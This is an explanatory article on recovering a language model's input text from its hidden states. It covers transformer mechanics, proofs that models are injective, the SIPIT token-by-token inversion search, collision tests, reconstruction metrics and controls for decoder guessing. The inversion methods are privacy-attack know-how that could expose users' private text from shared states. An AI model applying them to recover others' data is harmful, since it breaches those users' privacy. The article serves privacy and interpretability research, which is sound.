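# Reconstructing input text from the layers of a language model

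## What does it mean to reconstruct text from a model's layers?

Text reconstruction, also known as inversion, means recovering a language model's input from some of the vectors that the model computes while processing it. The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors a little, and the model uses the output of the last layer to predict the next word. The vector for one piece of text after one layer is called a hidden state, or in some papers a latent state, internal state or activation.

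Much of the interest in reconstruction comes from concerns about privacy. A phone may run the first layers of a model and send only hidden states to a server that finishes the computation. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, describe this case and that of search systems that store precomputed states of sensitive documents. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, add the case of an outside safety auditor who inspects hidden states for signs of factual errors or attacks and could keep a copy. These arrangements protect the user only if nobody can turn the states back into words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under mild conditions two different inputs almost never produce the same state, and they call hidden states "the prompt in disguise".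 Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, also use reconstruction to find where in a model a piece of information sits. If they can recover a name from layer 5 but not from layer 25, whether they can conclude that the model dropped the name in between depends on which states they read and what method they used to read them.

### One sentence, many vectors

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT and Llama models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If each word is one token, the sentence "The nurse called a doctor at noon" has seven.

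The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, this vector has 4,096 numbers. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) points out that the embedding carries no context. The word "called", for example, gets the same vector whether a nurse or a king did the calling. In many models, the embedding also doesn't encode the word's position in the sentence. *Curved Inference* (2025) explains that rotary position encoding, a common scheme, adds position only later, inside attention.

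Attention is the first of two steps in every layer. At each position, several attention heads compare the vector there with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. Each head turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then sums transformed copies of those vectors in proportion to the weights:

head output at position i = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) × h(j) × W

Here a(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, h(j) is the vector at position j, and W is a matrix the model learned in training. A head at "called" might put most of its weight on "nurse", and the vector at "called" would then contain information about who made the call. According to *Sightline* (2026), attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also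 move information between positions.

The feed-forward step comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It can combine information that attention has already brought to a position, but it cannot bring in more from other positions.

Both steps add their result to the vector that was there before. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as two additions, first the attention output and then the feed-forward output. Taken together, for one position:

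h(l+1) = h(l) + the layer's output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, so the embedding of "called" is still one term of the sum after layer 32. It may still be hard to find there because the layers add other terms to it. The paper also reports hints that some components clear space in the vector by writing the negative of what an earlier component wrote.

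After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at a position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers sometimes apply this output step to an earlier layer to see which token scores highest there, a method called the logit lens. To continue the sentence, the model needs only the output at "noon", the final position. The hidden state at that position is called the last-token state.

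The whole computation leaves behind a grid, with a column for each position and a row for each layer. Row 0 holds the embeddings.

| | The | nurse | called | a | doctor | at | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 | h₁(32) | h₂(32) | h₃(32) | h₄(32) | h₅(32) | h₆(32) | h₇(32) |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 2 | h₁(2) | h₂(2) | h₃(2) | h₄(2) | h₅(2) | h₆(2) | h₇(2) |
| Layer 1 | h₁(1) | h₂(1) | h₃(1) | h₄(1) | h₅(1) | h₆(1) | h₇(1) |
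| Layer 0 | h₁(0) | h₂(0) | h₃(0) | h₄(0) | h₅(0) | h₆(0) | h₇(0) |

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, seven words produce 231 states, or nearly 950,000 numbers. Attention doesn't use later words, so each state depends only on the word in its own column and the words to the left of it. This means that no state under "The" contains information about the nurse, and only the states under "noon" can contain information about the whole sentence.

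### Which states, and what kind of decoder

A reconstruction experiment selects some cells of the grid and passes them to a decoder, which here means any procedure that turns hidden states back into text. The "decoder" in "decoder-only" is unrelated.

Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct text from a full row, the states at all positions after one layer. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) try to recover the entire text from a single cell, the last-token state after one layer. The tasks differ most at layer 0, where the full row is a list of embeddings and anyone with the model's embedding table can look up each word. The last cell holds only the embedding of "noon". Anything a decoder recovers about the nurse from that column must have arrived through attention in a later layer.

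The number of layers is a separate choice from the number of positions, and it is easy to confuse with depth. In single-layer reading the decoder gets states from one layer only. The experimenter records a score for layer 10, say, then puts those states away and starts afresh with layer 11. In progressive inclusion the decoder keeps what it had. It starts with layer 0, then gets layers 0 and 1 together, then 0 to 2, and so on up to layer k. The quantity of interest is the marginal gain, the rise in score when one more layer joins:

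gain(k) = score with layers 0 to k − score with layers 0 to k−1

So "layer 20" means one row of the grid under the first protocol and a block of 21 rows under the second. The two protocols can give quite different results for the same model. Suppose a decoder recovers half of the words from the last-token state at layer 10 and also half at layer 11. The single-layer scores are equal whether or not the two halves contain the same words. Reading both layers together gains nothing if the halves are the same, but could recover nearly all of the words if they are different. A decoder with both h(10) and h(11) can also subtract h(10) from h(11) to isolate the output of layer 11, which no single row shows separately.

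In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used an early form of progressive inclusion, which they called cumulative scoring. They worked on BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. Instead of recovering text, they trained probes, small models that predict one chosen property, to predict grammatical and semantic labels. They added layers up because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, and higher layers may discard some of it, so a classifier at one layer could miss it. In principle, adding a layer can never lower the score, because a decoder or probe can ignore it, but Tenney and colleagues saw drops in the last one or two layers, which they attributed to the probe overfitting when given the extra layer.

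Their probes received a weighted average of the layers. A decoder can also receive each layer separately. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took the states after layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3-8B at one position and used them as 28 separate inputs. A later version added a 29th, a weighted mixture of layer-24 states from earlier positions. Their system describes in words what the states represent and does not try to recover the input, but a reconstruction decoder could take the same inputs. Progressive inclusion is also most useful when the decoder receives only one position. If it receives every position, layer 0 is enough to recover the text, and later layers add nothing unless the decoder is too weak to do the lookup.

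Decoders differ mainly in whether they use the model's weights. The decoder of Nikolaou and colleagues uses them and needs no training. It runs a copy of the model on one candidate token after another until a candidate reproduces the stored state at the first position, which gives "The". Then it tries "The" followed by each candidate, finds "nurse", and continues to the end. With T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials, or about 900,000 for the nurse sentence with Llama-3's vocabulary. Gradients help the search try likely candidates first. This kind of decoder can also check its answer against the stored states. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran a similar search on GPT-2, correct reconstructions reproduced the stored states down to rounding error. For a text with a wrong token, the mismatch accumulated by the end of the prompt was about ten orders of magnitude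 larger.

Someone without the weights has to learn the mapping from states to text from examples. Dong and colleagues, who tried both approaches, ran their own texts through the target model, recorded the resulting states, and trained a second model to turn states back into text. Zhao and colleagues used 640,000 Wikipedia passages to train a small adapter that converts a last-token state into input for an existing language model, which writes the text. Decoders like these have learned what ordinary text looks like, so they can fill gaps with plausible guesses. This helps when the new text resembles the training text, but part of a good score may come from the decoder's general knowledge of language.

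### Scoring the result

Suppose a decoder returns "A doctor called the nurse at night". How good this looks depends on which of the common scores is used. The values below are case-insensitive.

| Score | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole text is right, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Token accuracy | Positions with the right token | 2 of 7 = 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared pairs of neighbouring words | 2 of 6 = 0.33 |
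| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of words in the same order, gaps allowed | 3 of 7 = 0.43 |
| Token F1 and ROUGE-1 | Shared words in any order | 6 of 7 = 0.86 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning, as judged by another model | Depends on that model |

Token F1 combines precision P, the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the original, with recall R, the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction, as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). ROUGE-1 is essentially the same calculation on whole words. In the example, P and R are equal because both sentences have seven words. F1 ignores order, so the reconstruction scores 0.86 even though the doctor and the nurse have changed places. Token accuracy, by contrast, is too sensitive to position. If the decoder had returned "nurse called a doctor at noon", a perfect copy without its first word, every token would be one place too early, and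 token accuracy would be 0 while token F1 would be 0.92. Token accuracy suits searches that recover one position at a time, because their tokens cannot shift out of place.

Exact match is the percentage of texts recovered in full. Papers differ on what counts as "in full". *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), for instance, ignores capitals and surrounding spaces. Exact match is harder to achieve on longer texts, since one wrong token in a thousand is enough for a text not to count. Dong and colleagues found an exact match of zero on all their long medical and programming prompts, although token F1 reached 87% on a prompt of 4,112 tokens.

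A reconstruction can have a high F1 and still contain the errors that matter most to a reader. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the original text was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards and mentioned 18 films. The reconstruction had the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films. Token F1 was 0.77 because the stock phrases around the numbers were right.

There are two main measures of semantic similarity. One turns each text into a single vector with a separate embedding model and measures the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The other, BERTScore, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as less coarse than a comparison of whole sentences. Both are designed to give credit for synonyms, such as "phoned" in place of "called", but they also reflect the quirks of the model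 used to compute them. *StyleRec* (2025) mentions an embedding model that treats the word "lucrarea" almost exactly like an end-of-sentence marker, so outputs containing it can get inflated scores.

A bigger difficulty is that worthless output does not score zero. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of decoding language from brain recordings, found that fixed sentences produced without looking at the recording still got respectable BERTScores, and that flipping a negation lowers the score too little. Similarly, with hidden states, an older search method that Dong and colleagues tested recovered no correct tokens but still had a cosine similarity of 44 out of 100. Zhao and colleagues measured this baseline directly by training a decoder on states paired with unrelated texts. Its BERTScore was 0.40, compared with 0.78 for the properly trained decoder, but its token F1 was only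 0.09, compared with 0.48.

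## Does every layer already contain the whole input?

When a decoder fails to recover a text, either the text is missing from the hidden states or the decoder could not find it there. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the text is practically never missing. They prove that two different texts almost never produce the same last-token state in a decoder-only transformer. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. If a model is injective, only one text produces the vector at "noon" after the last layer, and someone with unlimited computing power could find that text by trying every possible text.

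The result is surprising because many of the model's operations merge different vectors. Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before each attention and feed-forward step, subtracts the average from a vector's numbers and divides them by their spread. It turns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into almost exactly the same vector. But a language model's inputs are token sequences rather than arbitrary vectors, and only finitely many sequences exist up to a given length. Llama-3's vocabulary allows about 6 × 10³⁵ texts of seven tokens, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has ample room for each to have a different vector.

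*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "invertible". Transformers are invertible on real inputs, but not on arbitrary vectors. The paper calls a model invertible in practice if someone can find the inverse function. The theorem covers real inputs and does not establish how hard the inverse is to find.

### Why two texts almost never collide

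Take two texts, s and s′, and let θ stand for all the model's parameters in one long list. Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state that the model computes for s. The squared distance between the two states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The texts collide for exactly the parameters where h(θ) = 0. The proof shows that such parameters are extremely rare and that neither random initialisation nor training produces them.

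The argument relies on real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is anything built from them by adding, multiplying, nesting, or dividing by something that is never zero. A transformer consists of such pieces. Matrix products are polynomials, and attention weights are exponentials divided by a positive sum. Layer normalisation divides by a square root, but a small positive constant under the root keeps it positive. GELU, a common non-linear function in the feed-forward step, is also real-analytic. So h is a real-analytic function of θ.

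A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, x² − y is zero only along a parabola, which has no area. The function max(0, x), known as ReLU, is zero for all negative x and positive for all positive x, so it is not real-analytic, and the proof does not cover models that use it.

For any pair of texts, it is now enough to find one parameter setting that gives them different states, because h is then not zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues build one by hand. If the texts have different last tokens or different lengths, they set the weights of every layer to zero. The layers then add nothing, so the last-token state is just a token vector plus a position vector, and they choose these vectors so that the two texts get different states.

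The harder case is a pair like "The nurse called a doctor at noon" and "The king called a doctor at noon", where the last token is the same. Here the proof uses a single active attention head in the first layer, with weights that make "noon" give nearly all its attention to position 2. The embeddings are chosen so that the head copies a non-zero vector from "nurse" and nothing from "king", which makes the states at "noon" differ. This construction needs three perpendicular directions that survive layer normalisation, so the theorem requires vectors of at least four numbers.

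The same reasoning applies to every other pair. The number of pairs is finite, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume. So if the initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, the probability that they produce a collision is zero.

Training could still spoil this if it funnelled many different starting points into the collision set. One step of gradient descent is

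φ(θ) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Near a given θ, the step stretches or shrinks volumes by the determinant of I − η∇²L(θ). Where the determinant is not zero, the step is locally reversible and cannot flatten a region onto a set without volume. The determinant is also real-analytic, so it is again enough to find one point where it is not zero. At θ = 0 it equals

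(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

where d is the number of entries in a state, and w is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the correct answer. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

The main theorem is about the last layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) applies the same argument to each layer. At any given layer, either some pair of texts shares a last-token state whatever the parameters are, or such collisions occur only for a measure-zero set of parameters. Layer 0 is the first kind because all seven-token texts that end in "noon" share a last-token state there. From layer 1 on, the single attention head used in the proof can separate such texts. In the idealised model, the last-token state therefore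 identifies the whole input at every layer except layer 0.

### Assumptions and exceptions

The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and at least one attention head in each layer. It covers training on single examples or batches, in any order. Von Strauss argues that it also covers a smooth, idealised form of Adam, the most widely used optimiser. It does not cover clipping the gradients, forcing weights back into a permitted range or updating them in low precision, although clipping and low precision are routine for large models. Whether injectivity survives these operations is an open theoretical problem.

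One can also build a model with collisions on purpose. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing. If two position vectors are equal and the other weights suppress every other sign of position, texts that differ only at those positions can collide. Random initialisation produces such coincidences with probability zero.

That probability is over random starting points, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular downloaded model. Evidence about real models has to come from tests.

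### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, Python code on GitHub, and two large text collections, C4 and The Pile. They recorded the last-token states and compared every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs in all. Because computers round numbers, they counted two states as colliding if all their entries agreed to within about one part in 100,000. They found no collisions in any model at any layer they tested. For four of the models, the distances between the closest two states were:

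| Model | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A separate comparison in the same paper gives 1.274 instead of 0.620 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Both values are far above the rounding errors the test was meant to allow for.

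von Strauss ran a similar check with film reviews and web pages on Llama-3 and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and also found no exact collisions in unrounded states.

Random samples contain few texts that are nearly the same, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B. They took the ten prompts with the closest last-token states, added each token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, and compared the results. With Gemma's vocabulary, one prompt gives over 34 billion pairs. By their count, the test covered more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

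The exhaustive test is thorough for texts that differ only in the final token. These are the easiest texts to tell apart, because the final token's embedding is one of the terms added together to form the last-token state. A difference near the start of a long text, such as "nurse" instead of "king", can reach the last-token state only through attention. The evidence for such differences is the sample of 5 billion pairs, a tiny fraction of all possible pairs.

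### Do deeper layers keep texts further apart?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance grows 620-fold between layer 1 and the last layer. Nikolaou and colleagues saw the same trend in GPT-2 and concluded that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between texts. But the states also get longer with depth. If a layer only doubled every state, all the distances would double too, but the states would contain no new information about the texts.

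To separate the two effects, von Strauss measured the distance from each text's last-token state to its nearest neighbour and took the 1st percentile of these distances. This margin grows with depth, but it stays roughly flat when divided by the average length of the state vectors at the same layer. Most of the growth in the raw distances therefore seems to come from the vectors getting longer.

Which distance matters depends on the kind of error. If someone adds noise of the same size at every layer, the raw distance is the right measure, and deep states withstand the noise better. Rounding errors in floating-point numbers grow with the size of the numbers, so a distance of 0.6 between two very long vectors can be harder to preserve than 0.1 between two short ones. The table therefore shows that the closest states are distinct at each depth, but not that the last layer holds a clearer record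 of the text than layer 1.

### Recovering the text with SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues call their token-by-token search SIPIT. To see how it works, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "nurse", "called" and "doctor", and each state has two numbers. Someone has a copy of the model and the stored states at all three positions of a text after one layer. The table gives the state that the model produces at each position for each candidate token.

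| Position | Stored state | If "nurse" | If "called" | If "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| 2, after "nurse" | (0.4, 1.1) | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.4, 1.1) | (0.9, 0.6) |
| 3, after "nurse called" | (0.7, −0.3) | (0.6, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.7, −0.3) |

Only "nurse" reproduces the stored state at position 1, so SIPIT keeps it. At position 2, it runs the model on "nurse nurse", "nurse called" and "nurse doctor", and "nurse called" matches. It finds "doctor" at position 3. The search takes at most nine trials, three for each position.

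Recovery can still work when the stored states contain some error. At position 1, the states for "nurse" and "doctor" are the closest two, about 0.14 apart. If the error is less than half that distance, the stored state is still closer to "nurse" than to any other candidate. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT recovers the whole text if the error at every position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates there and the search accepts matches within a suitable tolerance.

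Trying tokens in random order is slow with a real vocabulary. SIPIT instead starts from a vector that need not be any token's embedding, and uses the gradient to move it towards one that would produce the stored state. It then tests the untried token whose embedding is closest to the result. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. Random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. An older gradient method, HardPrompts, recovered none.

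The researchers repeated the experiment on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. SIPIT again recovered every token in 50 prompts of 10 tokens for each model. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position on average, which for Llama is roughly 270 tokens. The search took 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. In GPT-2 Small, the search took only slightly longer at deep layers than at early ones.

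SIPIT also worked on random strings of tokens. On GPT-2, it took 107 seconds for strings of 100 tokens, compared with 129 for Wikipedia sentences and 146 for sentences from the training data. Guessing plausible text would not help with a random string, so SIPIT must be recovering the input from the states and the model's weights.

SIPIT needs the model's weights and the states at every position, but the theorem concerns only the last-token state. Someone with only that state cannot confirm "nurse" before moving on to "called". They have to guess a complete text, run it through the model and compare its last-token state with the one they have. In the toy example, there are 27 complete texts to try instead of nine single tokens. For the seven-token nurse sentence with Llama-3's vocabulary, there are about 6 × 10³⁵ texts instead of 900,000 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method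 for this case to future work.

SIPIT also doesn't test the harder half of the theorem. At each step it only has to tell apart texts that differ in just the final token, so it could work perfectly on a model whose last-token states kept almost no information about earlier words.

### Why extra layers add no information when every position is present

Information theory gives a general reason why a decoder with all positions should not need several layers. Let X be the text and let S(k) be all the states at layer k. The model computes each layer from the one before, so there is a chain:

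X → S(0) → S(1) → … → S(L)

The mutual information I(X; S(k)) measures, in bits, how much the states at layer k reduce uncertainty about the text. According to the data-processing inequality, it can never increase along such a chain:

I(X; S(0)) ≥ I(X; S(1)) ≥ … ≥ I(X; S(L))

This holds because a computation cannot create knowledge about the text that was not in its input. Suppose, for example, that the text is one of 1,024 equally likely sentences, so that the initial uncertainty is 10 bits. Layer 0 identifies the sentence as long as no two tokens share an embedding, so I(X; S(0)) is already 10 bits, the maximum. Adding later layers cannot raise it:

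I(X; S(0), S(1), …, S(k)) = 10 bits for every k

When all positions are present, each added layer therefore provides no additional Shannon information. The inequality alone would allow later layers to lose information, but injectivity rules that out, so each layer on its own also holds 10 bits. If a decoder still does better with layers 0 to 10 than with layer 0 alone, the extra layers have made the text easier for that decoder to extract. Researchers use the term "usable information" for what a given kind of decoder can extract.

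The argument fails for a single position. If c(k) is the last-token state at layer k, the model computes c(1) from all of S(0), not just c(0), because attention brings in content from other positions. The states c(0), c(1), c(2) and so on therefore do not form a chain of the required kind. If the 1,024 sentences all have seven tokens and all end in "noon", then c(0) is the same for every sentence and carries 0 bits about which one it is, while c(1) carries all 10 bits by the layer-by-layer version of the theorem.

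In exact arithmetic, then, progressive inclusion at the last position would be complete after layer 1. If a measured curve keeps rising after that, the cause must be rounding or the limits of the decoder. The same causes must explain reports that attention discards most of the input.

### What rounding takes away

The theorem treats parameters and states as real numbers with unlimited digits. A computer can represent only finitely many parameter values, and a finite set has measure zero. Proving that collisions occur only for a measure-zero set of parameters therefore does not rule them out on a computer.

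Counting bits shows that rounding must cause some collisions. If Llama-3.1-8B stores a state as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the state has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible states, so some texts must share a state. Most possible texts of that length are gibberish. Ordinary text is much more predictable and takes fewer bits per token, so two real documents of that length need not collide. But a stored last-token state cannot identify every text that fits in the model's context window, which is far longer than 3,900 tokens.

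Coarser rounding causes observable collisions. Von Strauss proves a rule similar to the one for SIPIT: texts remain distinct if rounding moves each state by less than half the smallest distance between any two states. In the experiment, rounding stored states to 8 bits per number produced no collisions, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The 4-bit scheme spaced 16 levels evenly across a layer's full range of values, so a few very large values could make the steps too coarse for the others. A scheme that handled such outliers better might avoid some collisions.

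This is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues finding no collisions in the 4-bit models they tested. They rounded the weights, which gives a slightly different model that still computes finely graded states, whereas rounding the states themselves directly erases differences between them. The closest last-layer states were even further apart in the 4-bit models than in the originals, for instance 2.281 compared with 1.274 in Llama-3.1-8B.

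Long texts can also be hard to tell apart. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, when two texts are the same except that one repeats the last token, their last-token states get closer as the texts get longer, until floating-point precision is too low to distinguish them. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over a thousand tokens, one extra token changes the average by only about a thousandth.

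Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance in GPT-2 Small levels off instead of shrinking as texts get longer, up to about 500 tokens. However, they sampled ordinary prompts, and few of these differ only by a repeated token. Most of the closest pairs they found in Llama and Mistral were Python files that were identical except for extra line breaks at the end, which is close to the case in the proof.

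von Strauss also reports that the distance between states per differing token falls as texts get longer. Part of this fall comes from the measure. Two random texts differ at almost every position, so dividing by the number of differing tokens gives a smaller result for longer texts even if the distance between the states stays the same.

States may be hard to classify by token even when no two are identical. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that the states of similar tokens often fall into overlapping regions in the deeper layers of a Llama-style model. This is compatible with injectivity, because the states for "is" and "are" in thousands of different sentences can occupy overlapping regions without any two being the same. SIPIT can still tell them apart because it uses the preceding words to compute the exact state each candidate would produce,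 but a simple classifier given only the states will make mistakes.

A state can identify the input text even when the model makes little use of that information. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The model's next word was always "dog", yet no two passages produced the same last-token state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.046 apart at layer 1 and 6.227 apart at the last layer.

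## What does a reconstruction score measure if nothing is lost?

A last-token state almost certainly identifies the whole input text, so a decoder that recovers half of the words has failed to extract the other half. A reconstruction score therefore depends on both the layer and the decoder. Zhao and colleagues gave layer-10 states from Mistral-7B to five decoders, and ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.52. Scores also kept rising as they increased the decoder's training data from 10,000 to 640,000 examples, although the model that produced the states stayed the same.

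### Information that a particular decoder can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted enemy messages in code. By Shannon's measure, these messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are worthless to anyone who cannot break the code.

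Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain design. Let X be the text and S the states that the decoder receives. A predictor f assigns the correct text a probability f[S](X), and its surprise is −log₂ of that probability. The remaining uncertainty is the surprise of the best predictor in V:

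H_V(X | S) = lowest average of −log₂ f[S](X) over all f in V

H_V(X | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no state. The usable information is the difference, in bits:

I_V(S → X) = H_V(X | ∅) − H_V(X | S)

The definition requires that predictors in V be able to ignore the state, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. The arrow matters because one direction can be much easier than the other. A language model computes states from text in one pass, but recovering the text from the states may take a long search.

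Suppose the text is equally likely to be "The nurse called" or "The king called", so specifying it takes one bit. The state consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1. In the plain form, the first number alone identifies the text. In the scrambled form, the numbers differ for the nurse and match for the king.

| State | Text in the plain form | Text in the scrambled form |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | king | king |
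| (0, 1) | king | nurse |
| (1, 0) | nurse | nurse |
| (1, 1) | nurse | king |

Let V be the logistic classifiers, which add up the two numbers with some weights and turn the sum into a probability. On the plain form, a large weight on the first number reduces the surprise to almost zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. On the scrambled form, the two nurse rows have the same total score as the two king rows whatever the weights are. The best classifier therefore assigns a probability of 50% every time, and the usable information is 0 bits. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both forms.

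Suppose a later layer compares the two numbers and stores 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For logistic classifiers, the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit. If the layer gets the comparison wrong for one text in ten and discards the original numbers, the Shannon information falls to about 0.53 bits, but the usable information still rises from 0 to 0.53. So a reconstruction score can improve with depth even while the states lose information. A decoder that could already compare the two numbers would score the same after the error-free layer and worse after the one that makes errors.

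Usable information rises and falls in real models too. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for answers contained in a model's input, with the logit lens as the only allowed decoder. It rose through a run of layers, then levelled off or fell in the deeper ones. In one example, the correct answer "Google" had the highest probability at layer 26, but the model's final output was "Apple". The fall means that the model's output step favours the right answer less when applied to the deeper states, but another decoder might still be able to read "Google" from them.

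Experimenters have to estimate both terms of the formula from a limited number of texts. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. The bound shrinks with more examples and grows with the complexity of V, so a large decoder needs more data for a reliable estimate. Training also finds a good predictor rather than the best one. If the decoder that doesn't receive the states is trained less carefully than the one that does, H_V(X | ∅) comes out too high and the states seem more informative than they are.

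### What the decoder can guess

A decoder's knowledge of language affects both terms. Take a biography that opens with "Maria Lindqvist (born January 4, 1950)". After the name and the bracket, a fluent decoder would expect "born" without any help from the state, and then it has only twelve months to choose from. With some made-up probabilities, the gain from the state for each word is:

| Word | Probability without the state | Probability with the state | Gain |
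|---|---|---|---|
| "born" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.08 bits |
| "January" | 0.083 | 0.50 | 2.6 bits |
| "January", if the state misleads the decoder | 0.083 | 0.042 | −1.0 bits |

Token F1 gives equal credit for "born" and "January", although the state contributed over thirty times as many bits to "January" as to "born". The gain can be negative for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes and the last row shows, but its average over all texts cannot be negative for the best predictor in V.

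Research on text compression suggests how much a language model's own guesses can add to a reconstruction. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained an input vector until a language model reproduced a chosen text from it. The model with the largest capacity reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of text from books, but only 792 tokens of random text. The paper also measured the information gain, which *Progressive Cramming* (2026) defines as the amount by which the vector reduces the text's total surprisal under the model. In most of the models, the gain was similar for natural and random text, so the vector supplied about the same number of bits in both cases and the model's own predictions accounted for the extra length of the natural text. These vectors were optimised for storage, so the figures don't show how much a hidden state holds.

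Part of the advantage comes from writing one token at a time, because each token helps to predict the next. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) compared this with producing all the tokens at once and found that writing them in sequence roughly doubled the number of bits of natural text a model could recover per vector. Random text was still harder than natural text when the model produced everything in one step.

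A decoder can also fill gaps with facts it already knows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied decoders that answer questions about a model's hidden states in words. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of invented people and asked a decoder about those people. When the people's countries matched their names, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled among the people, it was right only 3% of the time, although the model had learned the shuffled facts. The researchers then taught a decoder facts about people the model had never encountered. Given the model's states, this decoder named the right favourite food 45% of the time. It could have got the person's name from the states, but it had to supply the food from its own training.

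The same could happen in reconstruction. If a decoder reads a famous name from a state, it may add the correct birth month from what it learned in training, and the score will count both as recovered from the state.

### Controls

Researchers have several ways to find out where a score comes from:

| Control | What the experimenter does | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong text | Trains the decoder on states paired with unrelated texts | General knowledge of such texts is enough |
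| No state | Gives the decoder a blank vector | The decoder can guess the text |
| Random tokens | Runs the model on random strings and reconstructs those | Guessing plausible text does not explain the result |
| Untrained model | Takes states from a model with random weights | The result does not depend on what the model learned |
| Control task | Trains a probe to predict arbitrary labels | The probe can memorise, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence |

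The wrong-text and no-state controls should give similar scores, because unrelated states don't help a decoder and it should learn to ignore them. Both controls rule out a score that comes entirely from guessing. The decoder of Zhao and colleagues passed the wrong-text test easily. But neither control detects the Lindqvist problem, in which the decoder reads a name from the state and guesses the rest. Without the right state, the decoder has no name to guess from, so the control score is low and everything guessed from the name counts as information from the state. Texts about invented people, or with shuffled facts, would be a better test.

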